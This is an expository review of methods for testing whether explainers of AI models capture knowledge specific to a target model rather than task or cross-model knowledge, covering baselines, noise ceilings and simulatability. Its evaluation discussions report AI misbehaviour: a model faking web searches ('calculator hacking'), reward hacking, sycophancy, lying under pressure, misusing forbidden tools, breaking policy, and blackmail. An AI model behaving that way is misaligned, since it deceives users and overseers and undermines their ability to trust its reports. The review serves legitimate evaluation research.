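# Telling explainers that model a target AI model apart from explainers that model the task

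## What is the difference between predicting a model and knowing the task?

In AI research, an explainer is a person, model or method that explains or predicts how an AI model behaves. The model it explains is the target model. An explainer can predict its target well without knowing much about that particular model. For example, if the target answers most exam questions correctly, anyone who knows the correct answers can predict most of what it will write. To credit an explainer with knowledge of a particular model, researchers therefore have to show that its success does not come from knowing the task or how AI models usually perform it.

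### Targets, explainers and simulators

The targets in this research are mostly language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and respond to a written prompt with more text. Some explainers work only from the text the target produces. A researcher can ask the target why it gave an answer, or show another language model the target's past answers and ask it to predict the next one.

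Other explainers read the target's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether the model's answer will be right. Early probes tested whether activations carried information such as the length of a sentence, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces their history. A verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that the company used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment.

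People want explainers largely because testing is limited. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that behavioural tests cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long interactions with tools are expensive to stage. A reliable explainer could predict what the model would do in some of the untested settings. People who oversee AI systems also want to rely on the reasons a model gives for its own decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, warn that if those reasons are systematically wrong, this oversight gives only an illusion of transparency.

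The true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, so researchers test an explanation against further behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, described a short piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. One explanation is that the parameter names caused the error, which implies that neutral names would remove it. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

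A simulator is a person or model that reads an explanation and predicts the target's outputs. Simulatability is how well it can do so. Mayne and colleagues have their simulators predict twice, once without the explanation and once with it, and attribute the difference in accuracy to the explanation. Researchers can also train explainers on prediction. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Concept Decoders* that prediction suits this purpose because researchers can compare each prediction with what the target did. But this training rewards any correct prediction, even one the explainer makes without modeling the target.

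### Four sources of predictive success

An explainer can predict a target model correctly by drawing on knowledge of the task, knowledge of how AI models generally behave, knowledge of the target learned from its past behavior, or privileged access to the target.

Knowledge of the task covers the right answers, which questions are hard, and what the form of a question implies. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call this knowledge question-awareness and argue that it inflates the scores of systems meant to predict when a model will answer wrongly. Blind guessing succeeds about half the time on two-way questions and almost never on open-ended ones, so a predictor can do fairly well by looking at the format alone. Their extreme example is SelfAware, a dataset that tests whether a model recognises questions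 it cannot answer. One of its questions, "Do you like to go to the mountains?", is labelled "unanswerable" for every model, regardless of what the model has learned about mountains.

Knowing how AI models behave in general helps predict a target model better than knowing the task alone, because models share habits, including mistakes, that can't be predicted from the right answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.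 A predictor that has studied other models can therefore predict many of a target's errors without having seen the target.

The same is true of behavior. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, in each subject of MMLU, a large multiple-choice academic exam. The other models' average rates correlated with Llama-3.3-70B's measured rates at 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Llama's own predictions, made after it had seen the exact questions, correlated at 0.20.

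An explainer that learns a target's peculiarities from its past answers has modelled the target, even without seeing inside it. For example, an observer who has marked several thousand of a model's answers may find that it is bad at three-digit multiplication when comparable models are not. This is knowledge of that particular model, like the knowledge a chess player gains of an opponent by studying their past games.

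*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2025) tested whether the target has any advantage in learning from a record of its own successes and failures. After training on its record, Llama3-70B predicted with 77.6% accuracy whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly. Qwen2.5-72B, given the same training, predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy. Neither figure shows much skill, since Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and always predicting success would score about as well. But the results show no sign that Llama gained anything from being the target.

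Privileged access is the stronger claim that a model can use information about itself which an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching what they do. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues count a model's report of a fact about itself as introspective only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not report that fact. They could not provide the full training data, so they trained the second model on examples of the first model's behaviour, which they assumed to be roughly equivalent. By this standard, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" is probably not introspective if the model has received plenty of negative feedback on its multiplication, because another model could draw the same conclusion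 from the feedback.

Some reports that look introspective fail this standard. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment in which a model reported its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. It was no more accurate than a different model that inferred the temperature from the same prompt and sentence.

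Researchers who work with activations use the term in another sense. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) count information as privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. In this sense, an outsider with a probe can have privileged information. It can still be hard to tell whether an explainer's answer comes from the target's knowledge or its own. In their example, a verbalizer receives the target's activations and a question about which country a person named Alice comes from. It may read the country from the activations, or it may recover only the input text and answer from its own knowledge of Alice.

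In practice, the sources of a correct prediction are hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) scored models on predicting how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. They say their evaluation cannot show whether a correct report came from the model's internal states, hints in the prompt, or general knowledge about language models.

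The line between predicting a model and knowing the task is also a little blurred. When a predictor learns that a model is strong in science and weak in history, Seo and colleagues treat this as a question-side shortcut. That seems right if most models are weak in history. If the weakness is specific to the target, the predictor has learned something about the target, though only coarsely. Knowing the target's most common response is coarser still. Zeng and colleagues note that if an edit changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, a predictor that always forecasts "no change" will be right 95% of the time. They therefore report how much a model improves on such a dummy predictor.

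### An example with 100 questions

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 yes/no questions and agree on 80. A predictor that has memorised B's answers and never encountered A will correctly predict 80 of A's answers. An explainer of A that scores 82% beats this predictor by only two questions, so its score alone is little evidence that it has learned anything specific to A.

Separately counting the 20 questions on which A and B differ gives a different result. The table compares the memorising predictor with two explainers that both score 82% on A.

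| | Right about A on the 80 shared answers | Right about A on the 20 differing answers | Total for A | Total if scored against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised B's answers | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Explainer X | 80 | 2 | 82 | 98 |
| Explainer Y | 64 | 18 | 82 | 66 |

Explainer X is effectively a predictor of B. Explainer Y makes more mistakes where the two models agree, but it usually predicts A correctly on the 20 questions where they differ, where copying B would always fail. Coin-flipping would get 18 or more of those 20 right about once in 5,000 attempts. An explainer that was right on all 80 shared answers and on 18 of the other 20 would score 98%, and that total alone would rule out copying B, which would score 80%.

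Even Y's 18 out of 20 needs a further check. When two models differ on a yes/no question, one of them is right, and if A is the stronger model, it might be right on 18 of the 20. Y could then score 18 by giving the correct answers, without knowing anything about A. A fairer set would have A right on ten of the differing questions and wrong on the other ten, so that giving the correct answers would score only ten. B might also be an unusual model, while A answers much as most models do. A predictor that followed the majority of models would then do well on the same 20 questions, and comparing A only with B would not show that it was predicting the majority rather than A.

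If Y passes those checks, it has modelled A. But this doesn't show whether Y has privileged access, because it might have learned A's habits from A's earlier answers. To test for privileged access, a researcher would have to give the same answers to an outside observer and see whether Y still did better than the observer.

### An auditor with a generic forecast

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI provide a real case in which the difference matters. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, so they took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the misbehaviour. They compared this with a naive forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model and so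 required no examination of the new one.

For GPT-5.4, the naive forecast did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer to the truth in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. This seems to be because many of the rates had hardly changed. Of the 20 categories, 11 had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer in 8 of those.

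An auditor who accepted the naive forecast as evidence about the new model would therefore have done fairly well overall, but worst where the new model differed from the old one. The clearest example came earlier, when GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour the authors call calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. A forecast based on the previous model's known misbehaviour would have missed this. The authors found in retrospect that auditing the simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. However, testing the target itself doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns of conversation, and the real rate was 35.2.

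Asking the model about its own behavior may not solve this problem. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give up a correct answer under pressure, and separately how often a capable AI assistant would. For the exam subject they use as an example, it answered 0% to both questions. An auditor who heard only the first answer might think it was specific to Llama.

### The families of control

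Researchers use several kinds of control to work out which source an explainer draws on.

- A task-only baseline is a predictor that sees the question and nothing about the target.
- A cross-model mean predicts the target by averaging the measured behaviour of other models, which also helps to estimate how much of the target's behaviour is specific to it.
- A swapped explanation gives the simulator an account that a different model wrote, to see whether the target's own account was any more useful.
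- A target swap trains or scores the same explainer on a different model's behaviour, to see whether its success depends on which model it learned about.
- An explainer swap keeps the target and the evidence fixed and lets a different model do the explaining, which bears on privileged access.
- A test on held-out targets uses models whose behaviour was absent from the explainer's training data.
- A planted behaviour is a rule or secret that experimenters train into a target, so that they know the truth about it and an explainer cannot guess it from the task.

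## How much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model?

Other models' behaviour already predicts much of a target model's behaviour, so we can tell whether an explainer models the target only where the target differs from them. For some behaviours the models hardly differ, so an explainer that does no better than a generic forecast hasn't necessarily failed. It therefore makes sense to measure how much of a behaviour is specific to the target before testing an explainer on it.

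### Four parts of a measured behaviour

Researchers can think of a model's measured behaviour on an item, such as a question or an exam subject, as a sum of four parts:

measured behaviour = the item's general tendency + the model's overall level + the model-by-item remainder + noise

The item's general tendency is the average behaviour of models on that item. The model's overall level is how far it is above or below other models across all items. Noise is the part that would change if someone reran the test, and the remainder is whatever is left for this model on this item.

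Suppose that models on average abandon a correct answer under pressure 40% of the time in law and 20% of the time in physics, while the target does so 62% of the time in law and 18% in physics. The target's average is 40%, ten points above the other models' 30%. Adding those ten points to the other models' rates gives 50% for law and 30% for physics. Ignoring noise, the remainder is +12 points in law and −12 in physics. An explainer with data only on other models could predict that the target will do worse in law than in physics. With the target's average as well, it could predict 50% and 30%. To predict 62% and 18%, it would need information about how this particular model handles law and physics.

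Knowing the target's overall level also counts as knowledge of the target, but that level is a single number an explainer could learn from a few test results. Only the remainder tests whether the explainer knows how the target behaves on individual items.

Researchers have to run the same model more than once to separate behaviour specific to that model from noise. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) did this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected about 350 answers to each problem from each of 15 open-weight models and measured the errors in powers of ten. Across problems, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of two answers from different models at 0.591. If the models' errors vary by similar amounts, about 59% of the variation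 comes from the problem, 32% from how the particular model handles it, and 9% from noise, so roughly a third of the repeatable variation is specific to the model.

The shared 59% includes habits of language models as well as the difficulty of the problems. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even after the researchers removed this trend, different models' average errors on each problem correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

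Researchers who ask a model each question only once could mistake run-to-run variation for behaviour specific to that model, even if they turn off its sampling randomness. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each test configuration 30 times. When they set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picked its most probable next word, scores varied between runs about as much as with ordinary sampling. Across 12 models, 26.7% of the variation in scores could not be explained by the benchmark, the model, the item or the other factors they could observe.

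### Corrections for difficulty and chance

Item response theory, from educational testing, uses a similar decomposition. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends only on the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. On the standard curve, a model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. For a model with ability 0, the chances are 50% and 12%. The second item is harder for both models, and the stronger model does better on each. This version has no remainder, so a predictor given the items' difficulties needs only one number about the target, its ability.

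*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a richer version that describes each of 41 models by 35 mathematical abilities. The researchers labelled every question with the abilities it requires, then compared the model's level with the question's difficulty separately for each ability. The description can therefore show that a model is good at algebra but poor at geometry, which turns part of the remainder into a profile that an observer can learn from the model's record. The profiles predicted success on unseen questions with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.89. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. But knowing which models are strong overall and which questions are hard also raises the AUC, so these figures alone don't show how much the detailed profiles add.

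Agreement between models needs a correction as well, because two accurate models will often agree even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Models A and B from the earlier example agree on 80 of 100 yes/no questions. If each is right on 90 questions, independent mistakes would make them agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Their error consistency is −0.11, because they agree slightly less often than chance predicts. If each is right on only 60 questions, the expected agreement is 52% and the error consistency is 0.58.

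A predictor that copied B's answers would be right about A 80% of the time in both cases, but for different reasons. When both models are 90% accurate, copying B works because B is usually correct, and a predictor with the answer key would do better, at 90%. When both are 60% accurate, a predictor with the answer key would be right only 60% of the time, and copying B works because the two models make many of the same mistakes.

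Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option. On this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

### The noise ceiling

Blandfort and Pawar estimate the target-specific share from two correlations. The first, r_pool, is the correlation between the target's measured rates across an evaluation's conditions, such as exam subjects, and the mean of the other models' rates.

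They then estimate the noise ceiling, c, which is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach. It is below 1 because the measured rates are uncertain. For example, if a subject has 20 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will often score 40% or 60%. For each model and evaluation, they simulate 300 pairs of repeat measurements and calculate the reliability, which is how well the repeats agree. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, because both repeats contain noise whereas a perfect predictor's predictions contain none. They drop cases in which c is below about 0.71, where more than half of the measured variation is noise.

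Dividing r_pool by c estimates how well the cross-model mean would correlate with the target's true rates. The square of this is the share of the true variation that the mean accounts for, and the rest is the target-specific share:

target-specific share = 1 − (r_pool/c)²

If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.67 and the target-specific share is 0.56. If the measurements are noisier and c is 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.8 and the share is 0.36. Without the correction for noise, the share would be 0.64 in both cases.

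The share does not measure the target's overall level, because that level does not affect correlation. A target that gave in to pressure 20 points more often than other models in every subject would have a share of zero.

### Shares on nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar applied this to nine models, testing three of them both with and without reasoning. They compared shares for eight of the nine evaluations, leaving out agentic misalignment. The table gives the average correlation between the cross-model mean and the target's measured behaviour, alongside the estimated share.

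| Evaluation | Behaviour measured | Correlation with cross-model mean | Target-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Accuracy in each MMLU subject | +0.83 | about 0.04 |
| Reward hacking | Picking a wrong option because it earns more points | +0.89 | about 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | +0.67 | intermediate |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | +0.73 | intermediate |
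| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | +0.46 | 0.62 |
| τ²-bench, transfers | Handing an airline customer to a human | +0.38 | 0.69 |
| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants differently by demographic group | +0.31 | 0.76 |
| τ²-bench, policy | Making changes that the airline's policy forbids | −0.09 | about 0.97 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | +0.30 | – |

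The capability result shows why the ceiling matters. A correlation of 0.83 leaves 31% of the variation unexplained, but the estimated share of 0.04 implies that nearly all of this was noise. Capability also has a smaller share than reward hacking despite its lower correlation, probably because the researchers used only 20 questions per subject for capability and 60 for reward hacking.

Failing to beat the cross-model mean on capability is therefore weak evidence that an explainer knows nothing about the target. There seems to be much more to know about the target on the airline policy, but the estimate of 0.97 is uncertain. The final test had only seven conditions per model, and the cross-model mean's correlation with behaviour was −0.09 there, compared with +0.32 on the development data. PropensityBench came fourth, although the researchers had predicted that its share would be one of the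 two highest. They use the estimates to rank evaluations rather than to measure exactly how much there is to know about each model.

Averaged over all nine evaluations, the cross-model mean, which excludes the model being predicted, correlated at +0.53 with that model's behaviour. The average for individual models ranged from +0.35 for Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning to +0.71 for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning. The models' predictions of their own behaviour reached only +0.24, even when they saw the exact test items. Blandfort and Pawar don't think self-prediction has to beat the cross-model mean, since the mean has the advantage of other models' measured results on the same conditions. They use it to separate shared behaviour from model-specific behaviour.

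They also describe the target-specific share as an upper bound on what self-knowledge could add, because a model might have stable peculiarities that it could never report.

### The choice of comparison models

The estimate also depends on which models are in the pool. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' deviation scores on 62 tasks. Within one group of frontier models, scores correlated at 0.90 on average, while Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the group. Ignoring noise, the model-specific share would be about 0.19 for a group member compared with one other member, and above 0.96 for Claude compared with any member of the group. Noise lowers correlations, so Claude's true share could be smaller.

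Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on 400 comparisons, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of frontier judges correlated at only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight judges. Someone who compared Claude Opus 5 only with the smaller models might conclude that its mistakes were specific to it, when GPT and Grok make many of the same ones.

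A pool can also contain models that are too similar to the target. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one based on the other, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of cases where both were wrong. If the pool included such a similar model, almost none of the target's behaviour would look specific to it. Blandfort and Pawar therefore leave out versions of the target that differ only in their reasoning setting. Whether to leave out an earlier release depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know what has changed since the last release should compare the target with that release.

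### How far models share their errors

Most recent studies find that models share a large part of their errors, though the amount varies by task. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that, across 50 questions, the error correlation is 0.679 between runs of the same model and 0.396 between different models. The calculation used above for the Fermi problems gives a target-specific share of about 0.42 for these questions, compared with 0.35 for the Fermi problems.

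*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this correlation comes from unexpected events, which make all sensible forecasters err in the same direction. This should also be true of the human forecasters, but they answered different questions.

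Kim and colleagues found less overlap on multiple-choice questions in a larger comparison of 349 models, where pairs that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time instead of 60%. Even where errors overlap heavily, individual models can depart from the majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. So on about 14% of questions, some model was right when the majority vote was wrong, and a predictor that followed the majority would have been wrong about that model.

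Choosing models from different families removes only some of the overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained probes on the activations of 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. The probes' errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The overall correlation was 0.28, about the same as for errors in the models' written answers (0.25). Reading a target's activations therefore doesn't guarantee that an explainer will find something specific to that target.

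### Same answers for different reasons

Two models can give the same answers while relying on different parts of the input. A target could therefore differ little from other models in its answers but more in which parts of the input drive those answers.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Surrogate Fidelity* to find out when an open model can stand in for a closed one that researchers want to explain. They gave 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families yes/no questions about short passages and measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much this preference changed, which shows how much the model relied on that sentence.

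For each pair of models, the researchers calculated r², the share of variation in one model's results accounted for by the other's. The median was 0.718 for the preferences, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Noise explains little of the disagreement over sentences, since repeated measurements showed that it would still allow an r² of at least 0.913. Another model therefore typically accounts for at most about half of the repeatable variation in how much deleting each sentence affects the target.

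The gap between 0.718 for preferences and 0.451 for deletions is less impressive than it looks, because much of the agreement in preferences is agreement on the right answer. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the medians were 0.498 for preferences and 0.428 for deletions. Among those whose correct answer was "false", they were 0.407 and 0.429. On questions that both models got right, the models agreed more about the effects of deletions than about the strength of their preferences. The study therefore shows that a high correlation between two models' answers is poor evidence that the same sentences drive them, but it doesn't show that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons.

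Similarity inside the networks was also an unreliable guide to their behaviour. Attention scores, which describe how much a network draws on each part of its input, were very similar across the open models (median r² of 0.904). But one model's attention scores explained almost none of the effects of deleting sentences in another (r² of 0.002).

An open model can still be a useful stand-in on some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time on the third of prompts where one part of the text most strongly supported its own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. On the favourable third, random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and a simple rule based on word overlap was right 63% of the time. The rule therefore achieved nearly two thirds of Qwen's advantage over chance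 without using a language model.

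## How do simulatability studies remove what could be guessed without the explanation?

Most simulatability studies, like that of Mayne and colleagues, compare predictions made with an explanation to predictions made without one (the no-explanation baseline).

The no-explanation baseline removes what the simulator could guess from the information it already has. If the simulator sees only the question, this is a task-only baseline. In many studies, the simulator has also seen some of the target's past answers, so the explanation has to provide information that those answers don't.

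### Predictions before and after an explanation

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two tests of whether people can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the target's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the target's output and an explanation of that output, and predicts how changing the input would affect the output.

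The forward test can be trivially easy. LIME, a common explanation method, lists the features that pushed the output one way or the other and estimates the output, so a reader can copy that estimate.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested LIME and four other explanation methods on two small classifiers, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and again predicted its output on the same new inputs. The explanations covered only the study examples, so they could not reveal the test answers.

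In the counterfactual test, the students saw an input, its correct label, the classifier's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the classifier's output for the edited version before and after reading an explanation of the original prediction.

The researchers also chose the inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Someone who always gave the correct label would therefore score only 50%.

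Before seeing explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on the reviews and 71% on the income data. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and explanations that compared the input with a similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 10 points. These were the only two of the 20 comparisons that were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one on average. But the study was small, with margins of error of about 8 to 13 points, so it could easily have missed modest benefits.

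The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would get the counterfactual questions right, so the ratings could not replace the test.

### Counterfactual tests without a baseline

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write in ordinary text. A person reads a question, the target's answer and its explanation, then infers how the target would answer a different question. The person can decline to infer anything if the explanation doesn't settle what the target would answer. The paper uses two measures. Simulation precision concerns whether these inferences match what the target does, and simulation generality concerns whether the explanation is informative about inputs beyond the original.

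Hong and Roth (2026) point out in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that this procedure has the simulator predict only once, with the explanation, so there is no baseline to compare the score against. Suppose a model says that robins can fly because they are birds with working wings. A reader will correctly infer that it would say the same of sparrows, but almost anyone would have predicted that without the explanation. If a reader's inferences are right 85% of the time, the explanations might have contributed a great deal or nothing.

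Letting readers decline gives some protection, but only if they can set aside what they already know about birds. It also means two explanations may be scored on different questions. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input so that an explanation covering only a few easy cases would have no advantage.

The missing baseline matters less when precision is low. If readers draw confident inferences from an explanation and are often wrong, the explanation is misleading, whatever they would have guessed without it.

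In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth restore the baseline by having the simulator predict the target's answer to a new question twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The baseline prediction already draws on the original question and the target's answer to it, which may reveal a good deal about how the target will answer a closely related question. Mayne and colleagues report a normalised version of the gain from adding the explanation.

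### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Even with a baseline, an explanation can improve the simulator's predictions just by stating the target's answer, which is called label leakage. This is a particular problem when the simulator has to predict the same answer that the explanation is about.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to control for it in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Their targets were language models that answered multiple-choice questions about common sense, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. The simulator was also a language model, trained on the target's outputs. During training, the researchers sometimes hid the input or the explanation so that the simulator could predict from either one alone.

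For each item, let x be the input, ŷ the target's output and ê the explanation. The expression 1[ŷ|x] equals 1 if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the input alone, and 0 otherwise. The expression 1[ŷ|x,ê] is defined the same way, except that the simulator also sees the explanation. The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the gain for each item, 1[ŷ|x,ê] − 1[ŷ|x]. This is +1 if the explanation corrected the simulator, −1 if it misled it and 0 if it made no difference to whether the prediction was right.
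2. Have the simulator predict the output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking.
3. Average the gains separately for the leaking and non-leaking items.
4. Take the mean of the two averages, giving each group equal weight however many items it contains.

Suppose 80 explanations leak and have a mean gain of 0.20, while 20 do not leak and have a mean gain of −0.05. The raw mean is 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15. The leakage-adjusted score is (0.20 − 0.05)/2 = 0.075. It is lower because the non-leaking explanations, which slightly misled the simulator, get half of the weight instead of a fifth.

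A good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious, so Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on the sentence pairs, so discarding every leaking explanation would leave very few to study.

The adjustment can change which explanations look best. On the common-sense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3% of one kind of model's answers when given that model's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given theirs. After adjusting for leakage, the model's explanations scored −1.3 percentage points, the people's scored 14.7, and those from another kind of model scored 10.3.

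These scores are rather unstable. When the researchers retrained the models with different random seeds, the score of −1.3 became 0.3 and then 6.3. When they used a different simulator on the sentence pairs, the score for human explanations fell from 4.3 to −1.1. Three of the researchers also acted as simulators on 600 items. Their correlation with the original simulator was 0.53 for judgements of which explanations leaked, but only 0.29 for item-by-item gains.

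### Why averaging does not cure leakage

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, object that it is unclear how averaging the leaking and non-leaking groups solves the problem. The gain within the leaking group can itself come from leakage. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined because the non-leaking group is empty. If all but one leak, the score can be high even when the explanations are worthless.

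For example, suppose 99 of 100 explanations only state the target's answer. The simulator predicts 69 of these 99 answers from the input alone and all 99 with the explanations, a mean gain of about 0.30. If the remaining explanation makes no difference, the leakage-adjusted score is 0.15. This is twice the score in the previous example, even though the 99 explanations give no reasons.

Looking only at the non-leaking group would avoid this, but that group is unlikely to be representative. An explanation counts as non-leaking when the simulator predicts the wrong answer from it alone, so the group will contain many poor or confusing explanations. For example, one question in the data asked when people buy more products. The chosen answer was "economic boom", but the explanation was "being able to use", another of the options. This explanation counted as non-leaking and misled the simulator.

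Pruthi and colleagues solve this by withholding explanations at test time, so the explanations can't give away the answers. A student model learns to imitate the target from examples with explanations, then predicts the target's output on new inputs that have no explanations. The researchers compare it with a student that learned from the same examples without explanations.

One test of this used explanations designed to leak the target's answer. The target classified film reviews, and the explanations highlighted 10% of the words in each review. The leaking version highlighted the first 10% if the target's answer was "positive" and the next 10% if it was "negative". One student trained on 2,000 examples without explanations matched the target on 92.6% of new reviews. Training with the leaking highlights lowered this to 88.3%, while training with highlights based on the target's attention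 scores raised it to 95.2%.

The target was right on 93.5% of reviews, so a student that knew the true sentiment of every review would match the target about 93.5% of the time. The student without explanations matched it at close to that rate, which it could have done by learning to judge reviews. The student with attention highlights exceeded that rate, which is possible only if it reproduced some of the target's mistakes. This is better evidence that it learned something about the target, although other models might make the same mistakes.

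People did not benefit in the same way. Pruthi and colleagues gave 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with highlighted words, then asked them to predict the target's output on 20 more, half of which the target had misclassified. The crowdworkers were right 69% of the time when the highlights came from attention, 68% when they came from LIME and 75% when they were random. The differences were not statistically significant.

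### Questions without right answers

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) also withheld explanations at test time, and it used yes/no questions without objective answers so that predictors could not rely on knowing the right answer. The questions cover 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power seeking. The test questions contain phrases that do not appear in the training questions, which makes it harder to succeed by matching a new question to an old one.

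The targets were two small open models, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna, and the simulator was GPT-4. For each test question, GPT-4 received the target's answers to the ten most similar training questions, with or without explanations, and estimated the probability that the target would answer yes. The researchers measured its error with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the estimated probabilities are exactly right.

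| Explanations given to the simulator | Mean error for Flan-Alpaca | Mean error for Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question that the target answered differently | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The target's written reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Words with the highest attention scores | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words chosen by integrated gradients, another attribution method | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method consistently beat the baseline, though a few greatly reduced or increased error on particular topics. Showing GPT-4 similar questions with different answers reduced its error in predicting Flan-Alpaca's answers on sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15. Showing it Vicuna's written reasoning raised its error on questions about situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27.

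To check whether GPT-4 had ignored the explanations, Mills and colleagues built an artificial target that answered according to a simple formula, and wrote accurate explanations of it. A vague description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving it the formula's weights reduced the error to 0.16. So GPT-4 could use good explanations. However, its error without explanations was more than five times as high for the artificial target as for the real ones, so there was much more room to improve. Ten human labellers who worked on a sample of the questions about Flan-Alpaca also got no clear overall benefit from explanations.

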